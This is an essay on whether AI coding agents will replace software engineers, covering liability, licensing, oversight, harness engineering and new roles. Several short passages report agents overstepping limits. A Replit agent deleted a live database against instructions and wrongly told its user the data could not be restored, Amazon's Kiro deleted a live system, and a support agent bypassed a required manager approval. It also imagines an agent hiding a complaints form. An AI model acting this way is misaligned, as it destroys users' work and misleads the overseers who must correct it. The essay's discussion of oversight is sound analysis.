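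Much of this applies to coding agents. After the double refunds, the shop could read the agent's log, add a test for the case, restrict the agent's permissions and have every other agent follow the new rule by the afternoon. It would have to explain the mistake to each human engineer and hope they remembered it.

Agents are less reliable when asked to explain their own actions. During a trial of the Replit coding platform in 2025, an agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing, then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data. Lemkin restored it himself, according to Medsker and Virmani. Logs of what an agent did are better evidence than its own explanation, and they can be more complete than an engineer's memory of an incident.

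Masley's argument also depends on the owner wanting the fault corrected. Waymo wants to stop hitting cats because it loses goodwill with each collision. But if the shop's agent wrongly refused refunds, the shop would profit from the error and have little reason to investigate. An engineer might object, or tell a journalist. Even if the shop corrects the agent, customers who lost money still need somebody to repay them. So people, or the organisations they run, still have to answer for agents, though this doesn't show that those people must be engineers.

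### Who else could answer

Ronacher himself describes how responsibility can move from a worker to a company. Before the Industrial Revolution, a weaver answered for a bad piece of cloth. Afterwards, the factory answered for it and replaced the cloth. He thinks software may go the same way if people manage to push accountability "upwards", although he doesn't see how that would happen.

Companies already bear most of the legal liability for their engineers' work. In most legal systems an employer is liable to outsiders for harm its employees cause in the course of their work, so a customer with a complaint about software sues the company and seldom learns who wrote the code. Having an AI agent do the work doesn't change this. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the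 chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that his case was unusually simple, with one victim, one clear cause and a tribunal able to hear it.

Inside the company, the person who answers for the software could well be a manager or the shop's owner, just as a restaurant owner answers for the kitchen. The owner might want expert advice before accepting the software, but she could get that from an AI agent.

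The AI supplier is in a better position than the shop to prevent many failures, but it usually uses its contract to avoid the risk. Under standard business terms, AI suppliers generally provide output "as is", make the customer responsible for checking it, and cap damages at about what the customer paid over the previous year. If an agent on a $200-a-month subscription caused a million-dollar loss, this cap would limit the shop's claim to $2,400. Many suppliers do promise to defend business customers against copyright claims.

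EU law is about to limit how far companies can shift risk onto consumers. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. Courts may presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, and manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a refund that never arrived, or free open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

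The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order AI companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs those claims. Medsker and Virmani see the withdrawal as a retreat at a time when agents are spreading.

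The new directive gives companies a strong reason to check their software. But it puts the duty on the manufacturer, which is nearly always a company, and does not specify who or what must do the checking. An employer that trusts AI reviewers more than human ones could meet that duty with very few engineers.

Companies can also pay somebody else to take the risk. Charlie Day, in *The only job left*, imagines individual experts selling "liability as a service", such as a linguist who approves an AI's translation of Dutch medicine instructions and faces punishment if it is wrong. He expects better experts to take on more liability and grow richer. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use almost the same phrase, but they expect firms to sell the service by guaranteeing results and pricing the risk of rare disasters. Their version seems more likely for large systems,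 because few engineers could cover the losses if a hospital's records leaked.

Insurance could still create work for engineers. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, insured boilers and employed inspectors to examine them, because each explosion they prevented saved it money. An insurer of AI-written software might do the same, but it might not need many engineers, since a few inspectors can serve many factories. Catalini and colleagues expect people to define what they want, machines to carry it out, and people to verify and underwrite the result, but they describe the people doing the underwriting as a "shrinking, over-leveraged layer".

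### Software has no engineer's seal

The law could protect these jobs by requiring a qualified person to approve the work. In India, AI can draft a company's financial statements, but only a human chartered accountant may certify them, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026). Indian law also requires drivers to keep "effective control" of their vehicles, which in practice rules out driverless cars. Either rule would protect the human job even if the machine became better at it.

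Some engineers have this protection too. US states license professional engineers, and plans for a public bridge need the signature and seal of one who took charge of the work, so neither the client nor a cheaper adviser without a licence can replace them. An engineer who seals an unsafe design can lose their licence and the right to practise.

Most software engineers have no licence that could be taken away. The organisation that sets the American engineering licensing exams introduced one for software engineering in 2013 and dropped it after 2019. It had attracted fewer than a hundred candidates. Employers didn't ask for the licence and the law rarely required it. For example, anyone may write or approve a shop's refund system.

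Legislators could change that, and some people want governments to require human accountability for that reason. In Open University's *Sue me, please*, law graduate Freddie Spindler suggests that AI-powered services should have a named, legally responsible person in the customer's own country, as building sites do. He thinks customers may come to prefer human tradespeople because they are easier to sue than a chain of foreign suppliers. But an online shop's customers already have a local business to sue, the shop itself. Spindler's rule would help engineers only if the named person also had to be a qualified engineer, and even the seal on bridge plans requires only one engineer's signature per set.

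### How many people it takes to answer

Suppose agents at one company produce 1,000 changes a week and a person needs 30 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours, the work of 12.5 people at 40 hours a week. Reviewing one in twenty would take 25 hours, less than one full-time job. A company might also review the riskiest changes closely and sample the rest.

| What people review each week | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
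|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 changes, 30 minutes each | 500 | 12.5 |
| The riskiest 50 for two hours each, and one in twenty of the rest for 30 minutes | about 124 | about 3 |
| One change in twenty, 30 minutes each | 25 | about 0.6 |

If each engineer used to write five changes a week, the same 1,000 changes once took 200 engineers. Even Collina's rule would then keep only about one in sixteen of them. Nobody can review well for 40 hours a week, so a real company might need twice as many reviewers as the table shows, but that would still be a small share of the original 200.

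More software would require more reviewers. Reading all 16,000 changes a week would again take 200 people, while sampling one in twenty would take 10. The number of remaining jobs therefore depends heavily on how much of the output people insist on reading. Companies have a financial reason to read less as agents improve, and some already let AI approve low-risk changes.

When reviewers read only a sample of the changes, whoever answers for the rest is also accepting a financial risk. If ten of the week's 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, a sample of 50 will include an average of 0.5 faulty changes, and in about 60% of weeks it will include none. A reviewer can use the sample to estimate how often agents fail, but most of the faults will still reach customers. An engineer's judgement helps with that estimate, but a company or its insurer can cover larger losses than an engineer can.

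## The view that deciding and delivering will stay human

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep more than responsibility for the work. In their June 2026 essay, they argue that AI won't replace software engineers, because writing code was never the bottleneck in software development. Someone has to decide what to build and take responsibility for what ships, however fast agents write the code, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better agents alone will change that.

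Surveys of how developers spend their time highlight meetings and debugging, but they don't explain what happens in the meetings or why AI couldn't do that work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore looked at engineers' accounts of which work is hard to automate. They found three bottlenecks: deciding and specifying what to build, verifying and being accountable for the result, and having the deep understanding that both require.

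### A sandwich with a shrinking middle

They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding means framing the problem, specifying the software and planning the work. Executing means designing and implementing it. Delivering means testing, verifying, integrating and maintaining it, and being accountable for the result. Engineers often switch back and forth between these kinds of work during a project.

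At the online shop, deciding means settling which returns earn store credit, and executing means writing the refund code. Delivering includes checking that mixed orders get the right refund amounts, releasing the change, and sorting out the double refund three weeks later.

AI compresses the middle layer, between deciding and delivering. The long decline in programming jobs suggests that this layer was already shrinking. In *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, the economist Brad DeLong compares the 500,000 computer programmers of 1995 with the 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers of 2025.

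The people who decide and deliver must understand the codebase, the business and its setting. An engineer who doesn't know how the shop's accounting system treats a negative payment can't choose a safe way to record store credit, or tell whether an agent has chosen one. In the agent sessions from open-source developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, users asked for help understanding existing code more often (19%) than they asked for new code (13%). Only 44% of the code the agents produced ended up in the developers' commits.

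Simon Willison (2026), a developer who has chronicled the spread of coding agents, agrees that understanding matters and says his value depends on how deeply he understands the problem and the agents' solution. But he finds that AI also helps him decide and verify. If other engineers have the same experience, AI is reducing the human work in the outer layers too. Understanding alone can't secure a role for engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that engineers need it as long as their teams make the decisions and are accountable for the results, so the need would end if agents took over both.

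### Essence and accident

The idea that deciding is the hard part goes back at least to Fred Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

Brooks borrowed from Aristotle to divide the difficulties of software into essential ones, which lie in its nature, and accidental ones, which come with the way people currently produce it. Anderson (2000), in lecture notes on Brooks's later reply to his critics, points out that "accidental" does not mean "by chance". With the refund rule, the essential difficulty is working out what should happen to every kind of order, while remembering a programming language's syntax is accidental.

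Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part would stay hard. Large programs are complex because no two of their parts are alike. They must fit rules and systems that other people designed, as the refund rule must fit both EU law and the shop's accounting system. Users keep wanting changes. And nobody can draw a program the way an architect draws a building, so its faults are hard to see.

Brooks thought the great advances of the past had removed accidental difficulties. Most observers credited high-level programming languages, which let people write in terms closer to the problem than to the machine, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Later tools had fewer of these difficulties left to remove. Brooks also argued that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Clients usually don't know what they want, he wrote, and can't specify it fully until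 they have tried some versions. An agent that never made a coding error would still build the wrong refund rule if the shop's owner described the wrong one.

Narayanan and Kapoor credit Brooks with explaining why the deciding layer is thick, but his argument protects less of the job from automation today than it did in 1986. He doubted that anyone could build a general tool that turned a problem statement into a program, and found it hard even to imagine how. Coding agents now do this routinely. He also counted design among the essential difficulties of software, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it in the executing layer, so by their classification AI already does work that Brooks thought tools could barely help with.

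Agents even help clients who don't know what they want. Brooks considered rapid prototyping one of the most promising ways to attack the essential difficulty, and in an afternoon an agent can build three versions of the refund page for the owner to try.

### How much one faster part can speed up the whole

Brooks supported his prediction with a simple equation. The time a job takes is the sum, over all its parts, of how often each part occurs multiplied by how long it takes. Speeding up one part therefore cannot save more time than that part used to take. If a part takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes this many times as fast:

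1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The earlier estimates based on Microsoft developers' time are for the case where coding is instant and *p*/*s* is zero. If coding takes 40% of the time, the whole job then runs about 1.7 times as fast. Agents that write code ten times as fast as people already give a speedup of about 1.6 times, so further gains in coding speed can add little. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that an instant and perfect executing layer would be only a small change from today. A tenfold gain would require coding to take up at least 90% of the time, and according to Anderson's notes, Brooks thought the accidental share was much smaller than that.

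The table follows a job of 100 hours, of which coding takes 40, and also lets the other parts change.

| What changes | Deciding | Coding | Delivering | Total hours | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 40 | 35 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding becomes instant | 25 | 0 | 35 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Coding becomes instant, but checking unfamiliar code takes 15 extra hours | 25 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 1.3 |
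| Coding becomes instant and AI halves the other work | 12.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Coding becomes instant and AI cuts the other work to a sixth | about 4 | 0 | about 6 | 10 | 10 |

The third row resembles what many engineers report now. Narayanan and Kapoor find supervising agents surprisingly time-consuming, and they mention that Willison is mentally exhausted by 11am from doing it. They also cite a study in which agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but increased releases much less. Whether the last two rows ever describe the job depends on whether AI can also do the deciding and the delivering, which can't be worked out from the formula.

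### Why decisions would move upward

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will hand more and more decisions to AI, but they think competition between companies will keep the deciding layer from shrinking. Once an agent can make a certain kind of decision well, every competitor can buy the same ability, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage. The value of human judgement then shifts to decisions that agents can't yet make. Because software keeps growing more complex, they see "no ceiling to this process".

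At the shop, an agent might soon decide how to split a refund between a gift card and a bank card, as every other shop's agent does. The owner and her engineer would then spend their time working out whether store credit brings customers back, and later perhaps deciding whether to run a returns service for other shops.

The weak point of this view is that it relies on what agents can't do yet. A growing supply of harder decisions doesn't show that people will make them better than agents. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to eventually make most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, long Apple's chief executive. The post notes that work came to rely on brain power after machines replaced muscle power in the Industrial Revolution, and raises the question of what brain power will be for once machines replace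 it too.

Higher levels also usually involve fewer decisions. A shop faces hundreds of questions about how its refunds should work and only one about whether to offer store credit. So even if people always keep the highest decisions, a company may need far fewer people unless it takes on far more projects.

### The engineer as crane operator

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the engineer's job to become like a crane operator's as agents take over execution. The agents would do most of the cognitive work, and the engineer would mainly supervise and control them. They had earlier predicted more broadly, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that controlling AI would become a growing part of people's jobs.

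In this comparison, a person can be much weaker than the machine and still be useful. A crane operator couldn't lift a steel beam by hand, but knows where it should go, watches for people underneath and stops when the wind rises.

Unlike a crane, though, an agent has discretion. Data & Society, a research institute that studied the oversight of agents in a computational biology laboratory, points out in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. The institute calls the space between the request and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". If the online shop asks for fewer complaints about refunds, an agent might write clearer instructions, or it might make the complaints form harder to find.

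Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them. *Human-controllable AI (2025)* suggests limiting the speed or scope of autonomous systems to what human supervisors can handle. Software companies can do this fairly easily when an agent only proposes changes, since a pull request can wait until someone reviews it. It's harder when the agent works directly on live systems, as Amazon's Kiro was doing when it deleted a live system.

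Crane operators keep their skills by operating cranes, but an engineer who no longer writes code may slowly lose the ability to judge it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI is now doing the work that gave them that practice.

Even if the comparison holds, we can't infer from it how many operators there will be. A crane on a building site usually needs its own operator, but one engineer can already run dozens of agents. At some container ports, the cranes have no driver in the cab, and one person in a control room watches several of them.

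The same essay includes a less comforting comparison in a passage about layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor write that automation eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 US census, that of elevator operator. Deciding stayed human, since passengers still choose their floor, but nobody earns a living from it.

### Three reasons that better agents would affect differently

Narayanan and Kapoor give three kinds of reason to expect that people will keep deciding and delivering: agents are unreliable today, decisions are hard to hand over, and people can choose to remain accountable.

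Unreliability is the easiest of their reasons to accept and the least lasting. They argue that today's AI makes so many mistakes that a team would risk its survival by shipping critical code without fully testing and understanding it. They concede that teams may one day do this safely. Much better agents would remove this reason, so it can't support a lasting role for human engineers.

Some of the difficulty of deciding what to build would remain. These decisions require knowledge of users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law, though agents could learn much of this by interviewing customers and reading sales records. Narayanan and Kapoor give a broader reason to doubt that agents would then greatly outperform people. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained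 people, particularly teams using simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They reason that vast amounts of computation help little in forecasting, unlike in chess.

If guessing what customers will want next year is like forecasting an election, people with good product judgement might stay competitive with any agent. But a company could still choose to replace them with an agent that judges just as well and costs a few dollars.

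Some decisions would still belong to a business's owner however able agents became. Suppose a loyal customer returns a coat one day late, and the shop's owner has to choose between her margin and his goodwill. An agent can predict the results of each choice, and perhaps which one she'll make, but the decision is hers because it's her shop and her money. This protects the owner's role, though, and she needn't be an engineer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that getting computers to do new things will require software skills, AI skills and knowledge of the field concerned, but they leave open whether today's engineers will do that work.

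The choice to keep people accountable is the most durable of the three reasons, because it doesn't depend on what agents can do. Narayanan and Kapoor write that even if the technical barriers disappear, people "don't have to cede control to AI" and can keep humans accountable through shared norms, law and policy. They consider this a more resilient way to control the pace of change than trying to slow AI development. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* says that in regulated and high-stakes work, handing whole workflows to agents may make explicit human approval more important.

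Their 2025 guide explains why they emphasize this so much. They wrote that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. A law that requires a person's approval is an external limit, but unreliability isn't, because better design can fix it. The difficulty of a decision is external only when the decision belongs to someone, like the owner's choice about the coat.

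But the guide also calls their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", and a prescription comes true only if people follow it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) show in *Humans in the Loop* that the law already keeps people in some automated decisions and removes them from others. So the third reason shows only that people could keep engineers in charge of software, which is a weaker claim than the "won't" in the essay's title.

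It is also awkward to rely on law to keep the work human in software. Narayanan and Kapoor chose software as an example partly because it has very few regulatory barriers, which makes engineers' survival there more impressive. But they also say that liability law and sector-specific regulation have already put most of the needed barriers in place. Both can be true if the rules are strict for banks and hospitals and loose for most other software. In that case, an engineer at a bank has legal protection that an engineer at the online shop lacks.

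Supporters of this view mention radiology as a field where predictions of replacement failed. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. But radiologists are licensed doctors, so this case doesn't show how much of their protection came from the limits of AI and how much from the law.

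Narayanan (2026) limits the prediction further in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to AI researchers. He defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also urged his audience to set clear boundaries on what AI does, and warned that simply accepting the loss of their work would strengthen the political backlash against AI.

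### Would competition end supervision?

One objection is that supervision costs money, so companies that drop it will undercut those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the well-known cases of poorly supervised agents, such as those that deleted live databases, go viral because the behaviour is unusual and irresponsible, and that these cases remind other engineers to be careful.

This reply deals with recklessness, but companies such as Meta also reduce supervision deliberately, and nobody treats that as a scandal. Unsupervised work that goes well doesn't reach the news, so the shock at the failures is weak evidence about how common unsupervised work is.

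A rough calculation shows how better agents reduce the incentive to review code. Suppose that having an engineer review a change costs a company $50 and catches half of the serious faults, that one change in 100 contains such a fault, and that each fault costs the company $20,000. Review then saves an average of $100 per change and is worth paying for. If agents become ten times as reliable, it saves only $10. Review would then be worth paying for only where a serious fault costs more than $100,000, which might be true of a payments system but is very unlikely for the shop's refund page.

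Companies may also keep the supervisors but give them too much to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* notes that this turns even the strictest form of control into rubber-stamping.

Law can change the calculation in two ways. Liability, like that in the EU's new directive, raises what a fault costs the company. A rule that every company must have a qualified person approve certain changes would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by skipping the step, which is why the choice has to be collective. In the example, though, the law would require a $50 check that prevents $10 of losses. People might still want to pay for the check, but they would be doing so for protection against rare disasters or to keep a human in charge, rather than for better software.

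Narayanan himself doesn't expect the market to favour human control without help. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) attribute the field's bias towards automating people's work partly to economic incentives. They argue that AI could develop in other directions, including tools that make teams of people and AI systems more capable.

It's hard to tell how much supervision companies have already dropped. Narayanan and Kapoor say the inability to detect a rise in poorly supervised AI use for high-stakes tasks is one of the most critical data gaps today. Without that data, neither they nor their critics can show whether such use is still rare or is spreading.

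## The view that cheaper software creates new kinds of work

Keeping people in charge of software won't employ many of them if companies keep making the same amount. Some engineers expect companies to make far more. They accept that agents will write nearly all the code, and a few accept that agents will also review, release and maintain it. They still expect plenty of work for people, because somebody must choose, shape and run the projects that used to cost too much to attempt.

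### Projects that become worth attempting

The argument starts from leverage, meaning how much output one person can direct with a given technology. Suppose the online shop's owner is considering five improvements and expects the refund rule to earn her $30,000, a size guide based on past returns $12,000, a tool that checks suppliers' invoices $6,000, a Polish returns page $3,000 and birthday vouchers $1,000. If each takes an engineer four weeks and costs $16,000, only the refund rule is worth building. If agents cut this to half a week and $2,000 each, everything except the birthday vouchers is worth building.

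The engineer's work also changes. Suppose she needs two days to decide what a project should do, however fast the agents write the code. Those two days used to be a tenth of the project and are now most of it. But her total work on the list has fallen from four weeks to two, so the owner needs a longer list to keep her busy. Whether such lists exist depends on demand.

Justworks' *What the Next Year of Software Development Looks Like* predicts that teams will build features they used to talk themselves out of and will stop putting up with small annoyances. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Software Engineering Splits in Three* (2026), Collina gives examples such as internal tools that were never anyone's top priority and automation of routines peculiar to one company. He would build a custom tool if at least two of three things are true: it gives the company an advantage, no product on sale does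 the job without bad workarounds, and it will have to change as the business does. In *Open questions about the future of software engineering*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes a "Product Management Bottleneck", in which deciding what to build now holds teams back more than building it.

In April 2023 Kent Beck, who developed the practice of writing tests before code, wrote in *90% of My Skills Are Now Worth $0* that 90% of his skills had become worthless and the other 10% were worth a thousand times more. The claim is well known, but his evidence was slight. He had just made a dull sentence punchier and realised that ChatGPT could have done it as well. He also admitted that he didn't know which skills belonged in which group.

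Two years later, in an interview that Willison (2025) quotes, Beck said that "having a vision, being able to set milestones towards that vision" and keeping a design's complexity under control were becoming more valuable, while knowing "where to put the ampersands and the stars and the brackets" in a language such as Rust was becoming less so. But his earlier post gives a reason to doubt that the first group of skills will stay valuable. He told people who found ChatGPT unimpressive that growth rates mattered more, and that it was improving faster than he was. AI could also improve faster than he does at setting milestones, as it did at polishing sentences. Beck doesn't claim to know how many programmers will be needed. In the opening of a later essay, which Conffab's *Programming Deflation* (2025) reproduces, he notes that economics gives reasons to expect both fewer and more.

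### Voss's forecast

Laurie Voss, a web developer who now works on evaluating AI systems, expects more of AI agents than most people who hold this view. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Voss (2026) looks ten years ahead and assumes that agents will take over the entire process of developing software. He thinks they are still mediocre at everything that follows writing the code, but he sees no structural reason for them to stay that way. He also assumes that people's need for software has no upper limit. Based on these assumptions, he expects no glut of developers, though their job may become hard to recognise as programming.

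To find out what the job would consist of, he divided the cost of making software by task and sorted the tasks by how soon agents would do them.

| Voss's forecast | Work | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Already collapsed | Writing code | Agents do it, and it used to be the most expensive part |
| Going soon | Reviewing and maintaining code | Agents are still not great at it but are improving quickly |
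| Next | Releasing software and making it cope with more users | Hosting platforms have already made releases cheaper, though he hasn't seen agents tackle growth |
| Possibly safe | Deciding what to build, defining "good", making software delightful | He hasn't seen anyone automate the first two, and agents' design work is poor |

He supports the upper rows with measurements. On tests in which agents fix real bugs, the best models' scores rose from about 50% to about 95% in two years, and on the harder tests that replaced them, the best models scored around 59% when he wrote. The last row depends mostly on what he hasn't seen anyone try, which is weak evidence about the next ten years. He calls delight the shakiest of the three.

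Voss has a better argument about defining "good", which is that nobody could know what good looks like without asking a human. But that human is usually the customer, so the need to ask them doesn't by itself give a developer a job, as in the example of the shop owner and the late coat. Voss expects developers to become product engineers, whose job is to find out what people want. He puts the pay at $240,000 and says nobody is training for the role.

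His assumption of unlimited demand is also uncertain. He gives good examples of unmet need in the terrible websites of dentists, schools and government departments, and in small businesses that run on a spreadsheet and a group chat. He also infers from developers' high pay that demand is practically infinite, but high pay shows only that good developers are scarce at present. In Tessl's *The AI Product Engineer*, Hannah Foxwell reports that she has more than once seen a development team finish all its planned work, which was new to her.

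Voss made an earlier version of this forecast in early 2025, when he predicted that AI would create many more programmers. In *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* (July 2026), he concluded that the new builders had arrived but did not call themselves programmers. New submissions to Apple's App Store had fallen for eight years, then rose 24% in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 80% higher than a year before. Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions, says 60% of its users are not developers and that users start more than 100,000 projects a day. So far, much of the new work is going to people with other jobs, such as a marketing manager who makes her own dashboard and is still counted as a marketing manager in the labour statistics.

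### Limits and checks around the agents

*Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) compares the change for professionals to moving from using a tool to managing a team. Engineers who already work this way describe it more concretely.

Many of them spend their time on harness engineering. A harness is everything in an agent except the model. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler (2026) focuses on the part that users build for their own codebase. She distinguishes between guides, such as written conventions, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which check its work so that it can correct itself. Some sensors are ordinary programs that give reliable results within seconds. Others are language models, which can judge meaning but cost more and are less consistent.

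If the shop's agents keep recording store credits as negative payments, Böckeler would have an engineer change the harness instead of correcting each change by hand. The engineer could add a sentence to the agents' instructions and write a script that rejects any negative payment with an error message explaining what to do instead.

Lopopolo (2026) describes in *Harness engineering* a team at OpenAI that did this kind of work full time. Three engineers started with an empty codebase in August 2025 and a rule that they would write no code themselves. Five months later, OpenAI's Codex agents had produced about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests for a product with hundreds of internal users. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

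The engineers set priorities, turned users' feedback into criteria that a finished feature had to meet, and checked the outcomes. When an agent got stuck, they usually worked out which tool, document or rule it lacked and had Codex add it, rather than telling it to try harder. They learned that agents overlooked important rules in a long instruction file, so they cut it to about 100 lines that pointed to other documents. They moved decisions out of chat threads, which the agents couldn't see, and into the codebase. When people could no longer test everything, the engineers let the agents run the application and read its logs.

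For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Then they wrote down what they considered good code and set agents to find and fix code that didn't match. People could review most of those fixes in under a minute. The Friday cleanup ended once the engineers could describe the work, and other harness work may end the same way.

Cheaper software has already created new kinds of work in some places. *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) records views from a retreat for senior technologists that the consultancy Thoughtworks held in Switzerland in June 2026. Participants thought the best teams don't write harnesses by hand. Instead, they said, agents review their failed sessions and propose changes, and people periodically prune the harness. Participants couldn't agree on who should own a harness. Some feared that a dedicated team would again separate the people who write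 software from the people who run it.

They did think harnesses were worth the trouble. In one experiment, agents fixed fewer than half of the design flaws a code checker found when given its raw warnings, and about 90% when given the same warnings as step-by-step instructions. This is one result from one retreat, but it fits Lopopolo's account.

### Deciding what counts as good

Böckeler warns that no automated check can tell whether software is correct if nobody clearly specified what they wanted. In an example from Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveller asks an AI customer service agent to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model made the change without approval, refunded the difference and told the traveller it was done. Those conversations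 would have scored highly in a customer survey. Somebody had to decide that following the policy mattered too, and build a check for it.

At the online shop, a person with this job might start the morning by reading fifty refund conversations and marking which ones the agent handled well. The accountant and the owner would disagree about a few, and she would get them to agree on an answer. She would turn those answers into tests, run them whenever the shop changed its model or its instructions, and investigate any score that seemed wrong.

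Most of this resembles what Mechanize's engineers do when they build graders, and part of it could be automated. One team at the Thoughtworks retreat combined fixed checks with a panel of three AI judges, and the share of changes ready to merge on the first attempt rose from roughly 60% to 80%. The owner's ruling on the disputed refund, however, has to come from a person.

### From idea to customer in a week

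Product engineers are responsible for building a feature and for whether it succeeds. Robinson writes in *Product Engineers* that they start from the experience they want users to have and work back to the technology. The software company PostHog says in *Product for Engineers is now build mode* that they talk to users, form opinions about what to work on, ship features on their own and find out whether they worked. It counts more than 100 start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator that are hiring product engineers.

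Fortune's *How cutting out product management enabled Kilo to compete* (2026) follows Šćekić, an engineer at Kilo, which makes AI coding tools. He designed and built a scheme in which customers' monthly bonus credits grow over time, and worked with a marketing colleague on the web page that sells it. He did not write a requirements document or wait for leaders' approval. Kilo launched the scheme after three days, and he released a revised version on each of the next five days as customers responded.

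This work is new for engineers, but other people already did much of it. Tornhill, in *Coding Is Dead (…But It Still Smells Funny)*, expects an "expert generalist builder" who decides what to build and how the system should work, and divides the job among agents. He says these duties used to belong to product managers, architects and technical leads. If one person takes over all three jobs, the engineer may gain a role while the company loses two. For the total number of jobs to grow, companies like Kilo would have to launch several times as many products as before.

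### Prompts, workflows and policies

Agents act on instructions in ordinary language as well as on code, so somebody has to maintain those instructions. Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Semi-Executable Stack* that software engineering is therefore expanding. They call prompts, workflows, policies and office routines "semi-executable" because they direct what a system does, but only after a model or a person has interpreted them.

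Their model has six rings. Code and tests are at the centre, followed by prompts and written specifications, then the workflows that connect agents, tools and people. The fourth ring contains controls, such as monitoring and rules for when to involve a human. The fifth is how an organisation makes decisions, and the sixth is its fit with law and society. Engineers have mostly worked in the first ring and partly in the second, and Feldt and colleagues expect the second to fifth rings to become engineering work in their own right.

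The instructions for the shop's support agent might include the sentence "Offer store credit where appropriate". If someone rewrites it to please a group of annoyed customers, three weeks later the shop could be giving credit for items that should have been refunded. Unless the shop kept the old wording and a record of the change, nobody can work out why. Feldt and colleagues would treat the sentence like code, with stored versions, tests before each change and a link from the wording to its purpose.

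They work through three cases, two of them from the car industry:

- SPAPI-Tester turns descriptions of software interfaces into tests. On 193 new interfaces it reported 23 failures, and 22 were real bugs.
- GoNoGo gathers and analyses evidence for managers who decide whether to release vehicle software. It saves its pilot users about two hours per decision and leaves the final judgement to them.
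- In an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it.

Feldt and colleagues use the cases to show that people can engineer a test process, a decision routine or a way of combining expertise. The cases also show AI reducing the human effort in each. A few people did new work to design GoNoGo, which now saves time for everyone who uses it.

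Feldt and colleagues' reply to critics has a similar weakness. They turn each common objection into a task for engineers, who must build controls if agents are unreliable and design the transition if organisations resist. This is sensible advice, but it would make any shortcoming of agents count as evidence for more engineering, and some of that work would disappear if agents became reliable. Engineers also might not do all of it, since Feldt and colleagues expect the controls to come from safety and compliance staff and the workflow rules from people who know the operations. They present the model as a way to diagnose where work is needed, and say their evidence for the outer rings is thin.

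### Citizens build, experts govern

The millions of new builders whom Voss describes could create work for engineers in another way. Laycock (2026) writes in *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern* that she often meets executives who have made an app over a weekend and want to know why their engineers aren't ten times faster. Laycock is chief technology officer of Thoughtworks, which sells engineering expertise. She regards the apps as real software that may solve a real problem.

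She answers that once a business depends on the app, someone must ask whether it protects customers' data, what happens when a service it relies on fails, whether it can pass an audit or handle a thousand times more users, and whether anyone will understand it in two years. A first-time builder thinks about features, as Laycock says she did.

Some evidence supports her concern. Voss cites an audit of vibe-coded apps in which 10% had critical flaws that exposed users' data. Feldt and colleagues add that earlier tools for non-programmers consistently raised the demand for engineering discipline.

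Laycock thinks engineers should build the platforms, limits and feedback that let others build safely, rather than spend their days repairing other people's apps. Suppose the shop's marketing assistant wants a page showing which customers return the most. With no help, she might put names and addresses on a page that anyone can open. An engineer could give all staff a template that requires a login, hides addresses by default and records who looked at what. The assistant could then make her page in an afternoon without asking the engineer anything.

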